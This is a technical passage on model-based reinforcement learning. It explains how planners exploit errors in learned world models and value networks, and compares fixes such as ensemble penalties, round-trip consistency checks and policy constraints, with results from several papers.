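Whether episodes can end early may explain the difference. Evers and colleagues compared $\beta = 10$ with $\beta = 0$ on eight tasks, with eight training runs each. The penalty helped on tasks where an episode can end early, for example because the humanoid falls. It didn't help on the four DeepMind Control tasks or on a humanoid crawling task, none of which end episodes early. The crawling result suggests that early endings matter more than the type of robot. This is plausible, since a fall ends all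 further reward and so makes an overrated plan especially harmful. *Generative Trajectory Planning* found a similar pattern, with optimistic scoring doing badly on Ant, whose episodes can also end early.

For humanoid walking, $\beta = 10$ worked best of the five values, and $\beta = 30$ was worse but still better than no penalty. Evers and colleagues now use 10 on tasks that can end early and 0 on all others, but they have not tested this rule on other benchmarks.

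Also penalizing uncertainty when choosing real actions brought no further improvement on four humanoid tasks. The gains from the sweep therefore come from training a better policy network, and they don't show that a penalty makes the planner more reliable when it acts.

### A disagreement penalty on Wall

Tian and colleagues tested a penalty in the acting planner itself. They retrained four copies of DINO-WM's predictor and made CEM penalize disagreement among the four copies and the original. On Wall, the success rate of the final plan rose from 0.39 to 0.61. Retraining the model on corrected position labels had raised it to 0.82, so the penalty achieved about half of that improvement without requiring anyone to find the labeling fault.

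The penalty probably improved results, even though all five networks learned from the same faulty labels, because many failing plans on Wall used actions larger than any in the training data. The networks' predictions can share the same wrong rate of movement for ordinary actions and still differ for extreme ones. The penalty would then steer the search away from extreme actions but leave the shared error in place.

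The penalty did less well than checking whether a plan's actions match its predicted movements, which reached 0.76. The penalty also requires training several predictors, which takes a lot of compute for a large world model.

### Exploiting the uncertainty estimate

A penalized planner still searches for high scores, so it can also exploit errors in the uncertainty estimate. Disagreement between the models doesn't measure errors they share, so the planner favors plans that all the models overrate by similar amounts. These plans have a high mean score and a small penalty.

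Even if the uncertainty estimate is mostly reliable, a large search will probably find the rare candidate plans whose error the penalty doesn't cover. Too little data can also distort the estimate. Vlastelica and colleagues warn that an agent may then enter unsafe regions because it underestimates the uncertainty there.

The main reply is that a penalty only has to reverse the ranking between a bad plan and a good one for the same problem:

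$$\beta\,(u_{\text{bad}} - u_{\text{good}}) > \bar R_{\text{bad}} - \bar R_{\text{good}}$$

Tian and colleagues use this argument for their own check, but it also applies to disagreement between models. An estimate that is too small for both plans can still satisfy the inequality. Exploiting model errors also becomes harder, because the search must now find an action sequence that all the models mispredict in the same way.

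Rerunning the adversarial-rate test with the penalty on shows whether this is enough for a given planner. If the rate stays high, raising $\beta$ is unlikely to help, because the models probably share the remaining errors. Better data or a penalty based on other information would be more promising.

### Caution and exploration

Too much pessimism can also prevent an agent from improving its model. If the agent avoids a region because it has little data there, it never collects the data that would show whether the region is good. By contrast, a planner without a penalty gradually corrects its optimistic errors by acting on them and then training on the disappointing results.

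COPlanner's solution is to change the sign of the uncertainty term depending on where the agent acts. At each decision, the agent's policy proposes several actions, and the planner rolls each one forward in the model for a few steps. It then scores the rollouts by

$$\sum_t r_t - \beta_c \sum_t u_t \ \text{ (imagined)}, \qquad \sum_t r_t + \beta_o \sum_t u_t \ \text{ (real)}$$

When the agent trains its policy on imagined experience from the model, it avoids uncertain plans, because following them would only train it on the model's mistakes. In the real environment, it seeks out plans that are both promising and uncertain, and uses the results to retrain the model. Wang and colleagues report that adding COPlanner nearly doubled the sample efficiency of existing methods. They also report that it raised performance by 32.8% on tasks from Gym, a collection of simulated environments, and on the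 DeepMind Control Suite by 16.9% with state inputs and 9.6% with images.

Vlastelica and colleagues use their bonus for the same purpose. Without it, their BridgeMaze agent found one route to the goal and explored little else, but with the bonus it covered much more of the maze. Evers and colleagues penalize imagined plans but apply neither a penalty nor a bonus to real ones. They argue that an agent should act on its model's errors while it is still learning, because doing so collects the data to fix them.

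This division works only if the agent can retrain its model and real mistakes are tolerable. When the world model is fixed, as on Wall, a failed plan does not improve it, so there is no benefit in seeking uncertainty. The approach of Liu and colleagues is more suitable for a robot that is still learning but could damage something. It uses worst-case estimates for collisions but does not penalize the reward, so the robot can still try unfamiliar plans that every model predicts to be safe.

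## Keeping plans close to the data and consistent with themselves

Disagreement between models is one warning that a plan relies on a faulty prediction. A planner can also use the recorded data directly, either by limiting its search to plans that resemble the data or by checking whether a plan's actions fit the movements the model predicts for them. Most of these methods need only one world model. They all risk rejecting a good plan just because the data contains nothing like it.

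### Clipping actions

The simplest restriction is to clip every sampled action to the range of the training data. Tian and colleagues tried this with CEM on three tasks.

| Task | Success, plain | Success, clipped | Adversarial rate, plain | Adversarial rate, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.39 | 0.52 | 52% | 37% |
| Cube | 0.64 | 0.61 | 16% | 16% |
| TwoRoom | 0.77 | 0.70 | 7% | 1% |

Clipping helped on Wall, where many failing plans used oversized actions, but not on Cube, where the failing plans combined ordinary actions in a bad order.

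In TwoRoom, the search found fewer working plans with clipping, although it abandoned almost none of them. The rates in the table imply that it found a working plan at some iteration for about 141 of the 200 problems, compared with 165 without clipping. Actions larger than any in the data apparently make some goals easier to reach within a plan's 25 steps.

*CLAW* (2026) applies a stricter rule to a world model whose actions are themselves learned vectors. Before each rollout, it replaces every sampled vector with its nearest neighbor from a reference set. This limits CEM to actions like those the model was trained on, but CEM can still combine them in new orders, so the rule doesn't exclude failures like those on Cube.

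### Sampling from a policy trained on the data

A policy that imitates the recorded behavior can restrict whole sequences of actions. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold (2020), in *Model-Based Offline Planning*, train such a policy to predict the recorded action from the current state and the previous action. Their planner, MBOP, is a variant of MPPI for systems where all the data come from old logs:

1. At each predicted state, take the action that the policy proposes and add Gaussian noise.
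2. Average the result with the previous plan's action for that step, and roll the model forward.
3. Score the candidate by its predicted rewards plus a learned estimate of the return after the last step.
4. Average all candidates with weights proportional to $\exp(\kappa \hat R)$, where $\kappa = 1/\lambda$.

On each of three simulated running and hopping tasks, MBOP scored higher on average than MOPO with data from a mediocre policy or from a mix of mediocre and expert policies, although the scores varied widely between runs. It did worse with more varied data. On the hopping task, it scored 12.4 out of roughly 100 with such data, while MBPO, an algorithm that trains a policy inside a learned model, scored 49.8.

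Argenson and Dulac-Arnold think the imitating policy is the likely cause. A network trained to minimize squared error predicts the average of the recorded actions. If half the drivers in a log pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the policy proposes driving straight at it.

Replacing the policy with Gaussian noise lowered the reward on a walking task. The policy therefore helped, but not necessarily by reducing exploitation of model errors, since good proposals also make the search easier.

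The planner may never sample a good plan that differs from the logged behavior. Suppose the plan needs an action at least two standard deviations above the policy's proposal at each of five steps. Ignoring the averaging in step 2, a candidate meets this condition with probability $0.023^5$, or about one in 160 million. The researchers saw a milder form of this problem when they told a four-legged robot to walk in new directions. The planner could steer the robot, but the policy and the value estimate still biased it toward walking forward, as in the data.

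Two later methods differ in how strictly they exclude unfamiliar plans. *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning* (2021) also samples from a policy trained on the data, then discards every candidate whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold at any step, however high its predicted return. *Exploring Temporal Context-Aware Physical Grounding in Latent World Models* (2026) draws some of the candidates in each CEM iteration from a generative model trained on the data and the rest from the usual Gaussian. Good unfamiliar plans can therefore still be selected, but so can overrated ones, because the generative model doesn't change how candidates are scored.

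### Penalizing unlikely trajectories

A planner can also sample freely and subtract a penalty for trajectories that look unlike the data. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, get this penalty from a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove artificial noise from recorded data. Its input $x_t$ is a short window of states and actions, and its output $h(x_t)$ is the cleaned-up window. The planner maximizes

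$$J = \hat R - \alpha \sum_t \|h(x_t) - x_t\|^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the penalty weight. A familiar window needs little correction, while an unfamiliar one usually needs a lot.

The correction is related to the probability density of the data. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_n$, the best possible denoiser satisfies

$$h(x) - x = \sigma_n^2\,\nabla \log p(x)$$

where $p$ is the density of the noisy data. The correction therefore points toward more probable windows. For a single Gaussian cluster of data in one dimension, the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the center, exactly as the negative log density does.

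If the data form two equal clusters, however, the log density is flat at the midpoint between them. The autoencoder's correction is zero there, so the midpoint gets no penalty even if it is far from any data. Boney and colleagues argue that planning won't exploit the autoencoder's errors, because the autoencoder models the gradient of the log density. This argument is weaker for CEM, which uses only the size of the correction and could settle on such a midpoint.

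Exploitation occurred on half-cheetah with models trained on five episodes. With the gradient-based optimizer Adam, the true return fell over the planning iterations while the predicted return stayed high. The denoising penalty prevented this. CEM had the same problem to a lesser degree, and there was no noticeable exploitation on cartpole, which has only one action dimension.

The penalty also helped planners that already used a PETS ensemble. On half-cheetah, with models trained for 300 episodes, it raised CEM's average return from 10,955 to 12,967. The returns had a standard deviation of about 3,000, and the test covered only three models and five episodes, so the size of this gain is uncertain. Planning with Adam failed completely without the penalty but reached a return of 12,796 with it.

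A plan can resemble the data and still be better than anything in it. In another experiment, the planner had to raise the output of a simulated chemical reactor by adjusting three valves. Without the penalty, it proposed abrupt valve changes that violated the pressure limit in the simulator. With the penalty, it reached the target much faster than the conventional controllers that had produced the training data.

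An agent that used the penalty from the start learned to run within a few episodes, sooner than PETS, but it stopped improving after about ten episodes and PETS eventually overtook it. Boney and colleagues attribute at least part of the plateau to a lack of exploration, which disagreement penalties can cause too.

### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues propose a penalty that uses an inverse-dynamics network, which infers the action between two consecutive states. The planner applies this network to the states that the world model predicts for a candidate plan, and penalizes the plan if the inferred actions differ from the planned ones. They call this the round-trip check, because it goes from actions to predicted states and back. The penalty doesn't depend directly on how familiar the plan is.

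The world models they tested predict one latent state for every block of five actions, so the network infers the sum of each block. If $a_t$ is the $t$-th block, $s(a_t)$ its sum, $g$ the inverse-dynamics network and $H$ the number of blocks, the candidate's residual is

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\|g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\|^2$$

The planner then minimizes

$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + w\,r(a), \qquad w = \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}$$

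where $\hat c$ is the predicted cost and $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the standard deviation over the current candidates, as in their disagreement penalty. They chose $\beta$ from four values using about 50 separate problems per task.

The network has two hidden layers and learns from consecutive frames in the world model's training data. Training took 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube, and the network increased planning time by 0.2% and 3.1%, respectively.

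#### Why the check uses sums

Two states five actions apart don't determine the individual actions between them. An agent that moves 3, 1, 0, 0 and 1 units ends up in the same place as one that moves 1 unit five times, if nothing is in the way. A network trained to infer each action can do no better than predict the average over all the action sequences that connect the two states. On TwoRoom, the network that inferred the sum of the actions explained 96% of the variance in those sums, while one that inferred individual actions did slightly worse than always predicting the mean action.

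This matters because, as Tian and colleagues show, the error for individual actions has two parts. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the $i$-th inferred action in a block of $k$ and the planned one, and $\bar d$ the average difference. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|d_i\|^2 = \frac{1}{k}\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{k} d_i\Big\|^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\|d_i - \bar d\|^2$$

The first part compares the sums. The second compares how the actions vary within the block. No network could infer this variation from the two states, so the second part penalizes good plans for it.

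Suppose the predicted states for two plans both show a movement of 5 units, and the network's best guess is five actions of 1.

| | Good plan | Overrated plan |
|---|---|---|
| Planned actions | 3, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Planned sum | 5 | 10 |
| Squared error of the sum | 0 | 25 |
| Squared error over individual actions | 6 | 5 |

Comparing sums exposes the overrated plan, which will move twice as far as the model predicts. Comparing individual actions penalizes the good plan more.

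#### When the penalty reverses a wrong choice

The world model makes a wrong choice if it predicts a lower cost for a bad plan than for a good one. The penalty reverses this choice if

$$w\,\big(r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}\big) > \hat c_{\text{good}} - \hat c_{\text{bad}}$$

With predicted costs of 3 for the good plan and 1 for the overrated one in the example, any $w$ above 2/25 = 0.08 is enough if the check compares sums. If it compares individual actions, the left side is negative, so no positive $w$ works.

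If the predicted movement is wrong but still fits the planned actions, the check won't detect the error. For example, a model might predict that an agent will move straight through a wall at the speed its actions imply.

#### Results

The table compares success without replanning across thirteen combinations, ordered by the adversarial rate of the planner alone.

| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
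|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
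| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The check raised success in all seven combinations with an adversarial rate above 10%, and five of these gains were statistically significant. On Wall with DINO-WM, it cut CEM's adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. At iteration 20, the real share of predicted cost differences was still 80%, compared with 44% without the check. The final success rate was 0.76, close to the 0.82 the planner achieved with corrected position labels.

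On Wall, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65 when the search ran for 60 iterations instead of 30, though this was still far above the 0.28 of plain CEM. A longer search may eventually find plans that are both overrated and consistent. On Cube, doubling the iterations caused no such drop.

None of the six combinations with a low adversarial rate improved significantly, and five got worse. The largest drop was on Push-T with JEPA-WM, from 0.67 to 0.52. The check can't help much when a planner rarely abandons good plans, but the penalty still changes how the planner ranks candidates.

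The assumption about sums may explain some of the harm. In PointMaze, the actions are forces on a rolling ball, and a push early in a block moves the ball further than the same push at the end. Two blocks with the same sum can therefore lead to different states, so the network can be wrong about a good plan. Reacher's joint torques have a similar problem, and the success rate on Reacher rose only from 0.37 to 0.41 despite a high adversarial rate.

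A good plan outside the training data can still pass the check if both networks extrapolate well enough for their predictions to agree. However, the inverse-dynamics network was trained only on the same data as the world model, so it may infer the wrong actions for unfamiliar movements, causing the check to penalize a plan that would work.

### Other consistency checks

The round-trip check builds on ACID, which Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) introduced a few months earlier. ACID infers each action from the predicted states and penalizes any mismatch with the plan. Seo and colleagues report that it improved planning on six tasks with four world models and matched the standard planner's accuracy with substantially less computation.

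Tian and colleagues compared the two targets using the same small network for both. Inferring sums gave higher success rates than inferring individual actions, with 0.76 versus 0.64 on Wall, 0.79 versus 0.71 on Cube and 0.81 versus 0.78 on TwoRoom. With replanning on Wall, inferring individual actions reduced success from 0.88 to 0.76, while inferring sums barely changed it, at 0.89. The two targets are the same for a model that predicts a state after every action, so the difference matters only for models that predict the result of several actions at once.

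One can also use an inverse-dynamics network before planning. *FICReg* trains the network on real transitions, freezes it, and then trains the world model to make predictions from which the network can recover the action.

LEAP, the planner in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026), checks the predicted outcome instead of the actions. It decodes the last two predicted latent states into quantities such as object positions and penalizes their distance from the goal's values. Its gradient-based optimizer starts from actions proposed by a network trained on recorded trajectories. After the search, LEAP clips the actions to the allowed range.

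LEAP solved an average of 94.8% of trials on four tasks with LeWorldModel, compared with 77.5% for CEM. Most of the improvement comes from the better starting point and the different optimizer rather than from the check. In a separate test with 50 trials per task, CEM averaged 77.0%, LEAP without the decoded states 91.0%, and the full method 96.5%.

The decoder's only input is the world model's prediction, so if the model wrongly predicts that a cube reaches its target, the decoder will probably also place the cube there. The check is better suited to cases where the cost function fails to distinguish two different situations. It also requires a numerical description of the goal, which a robot with only a goal image may not have. It doesn't directly penalize unfamiliar actions, and Pham and Bera note that it doesn't guarantee that a plan stays within the data.

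### Retraining the model where it fails

All the methods so far, except FICReg, leave the world model's errors in place and steer the search away from them. Retraining can remove the errors instead. In principle, this is best for a good plan outside the data, because the model learns to predict the plan's results correctly.

Agrawal and colleagues tried two kinds of retraining to close the gap they had measured for their gradient-based planner. Retraining on the real outcomes of the planner's own plans requires a simulator. Adversarial training, which perturbs the recorded inputs, doesn't. Its target is still the original next state:

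$$\min_\theta\; E\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\|f_\theta(z_t + \delta_z,\, a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1}\|^2\Big]$$

Fixed limits keep the perturbations $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ small. The table shows success rates in percent for the gradient-based planner.

| Task | Original model | Retrained on the planner's plans | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 |
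| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 |
| Reacher | 42 | – | 76 |

Retraining on the planner's own plans helped only on PointMaze, while adversarial training helped on every task.

However, adversarial training has a drawback for unusual plans because its targets are slightly wrong. If an action of 1.0 moved an agent by 1.0, training might change the action to 1.2 but keep the target movement at 1.0. This smooths the model's response to changes in the action, but can make the model underestimate the effect of a real change. Agrawal and colleagues found that large perturbations of the latent state can significantly reduce success, while the size of the action perturbations made no consistent difference on Wall.

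These results provide little evidence about sampling-based planners. On the simulated tasks, the researchers report CEM's success only with the original model, and on PointMaze, the task where they measured the gap, CEM had almost none to close. Wall with DINO-WM would be a more informative test, since plain CEM loses half of the problems it solves there.

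## Short horizons, terminal values and replanning

A planner can also reduce the effect of model errors by predicting fewer steps. Many planners roll their model forward only three to five steps and use a learned terminal value to estimate the return after that. Most also replan after one or a few actions, which limits how far the real system can drift from the prediction. But the shorter the horizon, the more the ranking of plans depends on the terminal value, and the search can exploit errors in that too.

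### How errors grow with depth

Let $F$ be the true dynamics and $f$ the model. Suppose the model's one-step prediction is off by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state that the plan really visits. Suppose also that, for the same action, two states a distance $d$ apart lead to predictions at most $L\,d$ apart. The error after the next step is then

$$\|\hat s_{t+1} - s_{t+1}\| \le \|f(\hat s_t, a_t) - f(s_t, a_t)\| + \|f(s_t, a_t) - F(s_t, a_t)\| \le L\,\|\hat s_t - s_t\| + \varepsilon$$

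The first state is exact, so the error is at most $\varepsilon$ after one step and $\varepsilon(1 + L)$ after two. After $H$ steps it is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

or $\varepsilon H$ if $L = 1$. The table shows this bound for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

| Steps $H$ | $L = 0.8$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
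| 3 | 0.024 | 0.03 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.05 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 25 | 0.050 | 0.25 | 4.7 |

At $L = 1.2$, the bound is about 130 times larger after 25 steps than after three. At $L = 0.8$, earlier errors shrink with each step and the bound never exceeds 0.05. Balancing tasks tend to have an $L$ above 1, because a small difference in a pole's angle grows as the pole falls.

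These are worst-case figures, and in an ordinary rollout many errors partly cancel. But the search tends to select action sequences whose errors add up to a higher score, so the chosen plan can be closer to the worst case than a typical plan.

The depth in this formula is the number of predictions, not the number of actions. For example, the world models that Tian and colleagues tested need only five predictions for a plan of 25 actions. But differences also grow more over five actions than over one, so making fewer predictions isn't automatically an advantage. With $L = 1.2$ per action, a model that predicts five actions at a time has a smaller bound than a single-step model only if its error per prediction is below 0.074, the bound for five single steps.

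### Trading model error against value error

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) gave a theoretical reason to plan less deeply with a worse model in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They shortened the horizon by lowering the discount factor $\gamma$, which multiplies the reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With a lower $\gamma$, fewer policies are optimal under at least one possible dynamics, so a planner using a model estimated from little data has fewer bad policies to choose by mistake. The number of these policies has a similar effect to the number of candidates in the best-of-$N$ calculation. But a lower $\gamma$ also makes the planner undervalue later rewards, so the best $\gamma$ rises as more data make the model more accurate.

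A terminal value can make up for the missing rewards, but it has errors of its own. Sikchi and colleagues analyzed this trade-off for their planner LOOP. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, restate the result. If $J^*$ is the best achievable return and $J_H$ is the return of a planner that looks $H$ steps ahead and replans after every action, then

$$J^* - J_H \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[C_H + \frac{\varepsilon_p}{2} + \gamma^H \xi\right], \qquad C_H = \varepsilon_m\left(R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,\gamma^t + H\gamma^H V_{\max}\right)$$

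Here $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's largest one-step error, measured as a distance between probability distributions. The search falls short of the best plan by at most $\varepsilon_p$, and the terminal value has an error of at most $\xi$. $R_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the largest possible reward and terminal value.

Inside the brackets, a longer horizon increases the model term $C_H$ and shrinks the value term $\gamma^H \xi$. The factor in front also shrinks, however. If $V_{\max}$ equals $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the value of earning the maximum reward forever, the two effects on the model term cancel exactly:

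$$\frac{2\,C_H}{1-\gamma^H} = \frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon_m R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This doesn't depend on $H$, but the value term falls quickly as $H$ grows. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is $198\,\xi$ for one step, $65\,\xi$ for three and $7\,\xi$ for 25. The bound therefore gives a good reason to plan three steps ahead instead of one, but no reason to stop at three unless $V_{\max}$ is smaller.

The bound leaves out two practical reasons to stop early. It uses the model's largest error anywhere for every plan, but a short plan from a familiar state may stay where the model is accurate, and a longer plan is more likely to leave that region. A longer plan also has more actions to optimize, so $\varepsilon_p$ is likely to grow with $H$ for a fixed number of candidates.

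### The TD-MPC family

Hansen and colleagues designed TD-MPC2 to combine short rollouts with a terminal value. Its world model never decodes images, since accurate images don't necessarily lead to good control. The planner scores a candidate by

$$\hat R = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\hat r(\hat z_t, a_t) + \gamma^H\,\hat Q(\hat z_H, a_H), \qquad a_H \sim \pi(\hat z_H)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy network and $\hat Q$ estimates the return from taking action $a_H$ and following the policy afterwards. Without the last term, a plan would only be good for the next few steps.

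Besides proposing some of the candidates, the policy helps train the value networks. For a recorded transition with reward $r$ and next latent state $z'$, the training target is

$$y = r + \gamma\,\bar Q(z', \pi(z'))$$

where $\bar Q$ is the lower estimate of two value networks drawn at random from five slowly updated copies. Taking the lower one is a precaution against overestimates. The policy itself learns to choose actions with a high $\hat Q$.

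Lin and colleagues took their settings from TD-MPC2. The horizon is three steps and the discount factor is 0.99. The planner runs six iterations and scores 512 candidates in each, 24 of which come from the policy. It keeps the standard deviation of the proposal between 0.05 and 2.

With these settings, most of a candidate's score comes from the value network. If the reward is always 1, the three predicted rewards add up to 2.97 and the terminal value contributes 97.03. A 3% error in the terminal value is about as large as the three predicted rewards combined. Candidates end in different states, and the search favors candidates whose final states the network overvalues.

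### Why the value network overrates the policy

Lin and colleagues compared TD-MPC2's value estimates at the start of an episode with the average discounted return of 100 episodes in which the policy acted without the planner. The estimates were too high by 15% on a hopping robot with four action dimensions and by 231% on a trotting dog with 36. On two tasks from HumanoidBench, which uses a simulated humanoid with 61 action dimensions, they were too high by 746% and 2,159%.

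The largest percentages should be read with some caution. When a policy earns almost no reward on its own, even a small overestimate can be a large percentage of its return, and the planner usually earns more than the policy. Still, the estimates on the high-dimensional tasks did not converge toward the true values.

Lin and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between the policy and the planner. The planner chooses the actions that the agent executes and records, but the training target above uses the policy's action. If the value network overrates an action that only the policy would take, no recorded outcome corrects the estimate.

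A small graph with two terminal states, one of whose values is overestimated, illustrates how planning can keep a value error from being corrected. From the left side, a planner looking one step ahead finds a reward of 10 and correctly takes it every time, so it never visits the overestimated state and never corrects the estimate. When an episode starts on the right side, the wrong estimate leads the planner to the worse terminal state. An agent that followed the value estimates without planning would have gone to the overestimated state at once and corrected the error.

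A planner without a penalty normally corrects its optimistic errors gradually by acting on them. Here, however, the planner avoids the policy's mistakes, so the data contain too few of those mistakes to correct the value network.

A simple calculation shows how a small bias can become a large one. Suppose the network overrates recorded actions by $e$, and the policy picks actions that it overrates by a further $b$. Each target is then too high by $\gamma(e + b)$, and training pulls the estimates toward the targets until

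$$e = \gamma(e + b), \qquad e = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,b$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the final overestimate is 99 times the original bias.

Lin and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the planner's performance can exceed the policy's as training goes on. For three steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, it allows the gap to grow about 66-fold in each round of training, which is far too loose to predict the actual growth. In their experiment on the humanoid running task, the overestimate grew almost linearly over two million training steps when the horizon was one step. With a three-step horizon, it grew faster at first but then slowed down, and the agent eventually earned more reward. Shortening the horizon from three steps to one therefore made the exploitable part of the score worse.

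### Keeping the policy close to the planner

The fix in TD-M(PC)² takes fewer than ten lines of code. Apart from a small bonus for randomness, the policy now maximizes

$$E_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat Q(z,a) + \omega \log \mu(a \mid z)\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution from which the planner drew its action when the agent recorded this state. The second term penalizes actions that the planner was unlikely to take. With $\omega = 1$, the overestimate shrank considerably on all four tasks. The average return on 14 HumanoidBench tasks more than doubled, while the improvement on seven difficult DeepMind Control tasks was slight.

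On the two tasks where Lin and colleagues varied the strength of this constraint, $\omega = 0.05$ worked about as well as $\omega = 1$, and so did a policy that only imitated the planner. This suggests that staying near recorded actions matters more than the exact objective. They didn't measure how well the value network ranks the final states of competing plans, so part of the gain may come from better candidates rather than less exploitation.

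Evers and colleagues describe two other methods from 2025 that also bring the policy closer to the planner. BOOM pulls the policy toward the actions the agent executed, much as TD-M(PC)² does, but these actions become outdated as the planner improves. BMPC (Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control) trains the policy purely by imitation and keeps its targets fresh by rerunning the planner on stored states (reanalysis).

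Reanalysis brings back part of the original problem, because the agent never executes the new plans. Serra-Gomez and Moerland point out that, with an overconfident value network, reanalysis can also make a target worse by replacing an old plan that left several options open with one that commits to the wrong action. Their GEM-MPC keeps the stored plans and imitates one only if the current value estimates rate it above what the policy already does. This saves computation, but GEM-MPC can still imitate a plan that those estimates overrate.

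The next table compares the overestimates Lin and colleagues measured with returns Evers and colleagues compiled for the same tasks. The returns are those at 200,000 training steps for the hopper, 600,000 for the dog and one million for the humanoid.

| Task | Overestimate in TD-MPC2 | Return, TD-MPC2 | Return, BMPC | Return, BOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 15% | 262 | 872 | – |
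| Dog, trotting | 231% | 211 | 874 | 502 |
| Humanoid, slide | 746% | 79 | 357 | 471 |
| Humanoid, running | 2,159% | 29 | 116 | 330 |

Both methods beat TD-MPC2 on every task for which results exist. But BMPC's return is three to five times TD-MPC2's on every task, including the hopper, where the overestimate was small, so overestimation can't be the only reason for the improvement. The averages fit the overestimation explanation better. TD-MPC2 and BMPC perform about equally well over 21 easier tasks, most of which have few action dimensions. On the seven hard DeepMind Control tasks, TD-MPC2's normalized return is only about half of BMPC's.

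### Averaging over rollout depths

EfficientTDMPC, which Evers and colleagues built on BMPC, changes the score itself. Besides using several dynamics networks, it evaluates the value network at every depth of the rollout instead of only at the end. Let $\hat Q_h^{(i,j)}$ be the predicted return from the first $h$ actions, using dynamics network $i$ and adding the terminal value from value network $j$ at depth $h$. With $M$ dynamics networks and $K$ value networks, the planner maximizes

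$$\hat R = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left[\frac{1}{MK}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\hat Q_h^{(i,j)}\right]$$

For choosing real actions, they use four dynamics networks, two value networks and a horizon of six steps instead of three.

A final state that the value network overrates by 12 now raises the score by only 2, ignoring the discount. To exploit the value network as before, a plan must pass through overrated states at all six depths. If the errors at the six depths were independent and equally large, the standard deviation of their average would be 41% of that of a single error. Neighboring states tend to have similar errors, though, and a correlation of 0.5 would raise this to 76%.

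#### What the averaging does to individual plans

To test the effect on exploitation directly, Evers and colleagues took 512 stored states from each of four tasks and planned from each state twice, once with a single dynamics network and a single value network, and once with the average of all the dynamics networks and the average of all the value networks. They scored both plans using three steps in the real simulator, followed by the learned terminal value.

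The plans made with single networks had very high predicted returns, but in the simulator they were often worse than following the policy. The plans made with averages over networks had lower predicted returns but did better in the simulator. This is good evidence that averaging reduces exploitation of the dynamics model. It is weaker evidence about the value networks, because the simulator score also includes their estimate of the final state's value. A plan that actually reaches a state they overrate would still score well.

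#### Two answers about the separate contributions

Analyses differ on whether each change helps on its own. In the main text of a thesis dated June 15, 2026, Evers and colleagues added the changes to BMPC one at a time on four tasks, with six training runs each. Neither the dynamics ensemble nor the depth averaging alone produced a statistically significant gain, although the complete method clearly beat BMPC. They suggested that the changes might reinforce each other.

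In an appendix to the same thesis, comparing the area under each learning curve instead of the curves themselves reverses this conclusion. The ensemble gives a significant gain that grows with its size, while the gain from depth averaging is only weakly significant. The current version of the work, from later in 2026, presents both as significant improvements. On five tasks, the combined changes raised the area under the learning curve by 56% over BMPC. Across HumanoidBench and the DeepMind Control Suite, the complete method matched BMPC's final performance with 57% fewer environment steps.

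The newer analysis makes a more convincing case for the ensemble than for depth averaging, because the gain rises steadily as the ensemble grows from two networks to eight. The overall 57% also includes the effects of other changes, such as adding new data to the training set immediately and the uncertainty penalty on humanoid tasks that can end early.

### Making longer horizons usable

A horizon of three isn't a natural limit. With perfect predictions, optimizing more actions can only help, because the planner replaces more of the policy's actions with better ones. *ELVIS* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that a planner can profit from 15 steps if it controls how much the late predictions count. It plans with MPPI from camera images and computes the return backwards from the end of the rollout:

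$$G_t = \hat r_t + \gamma\big[(1 - g_t)\,\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) + g_t\,G_{t+1}\big]$$

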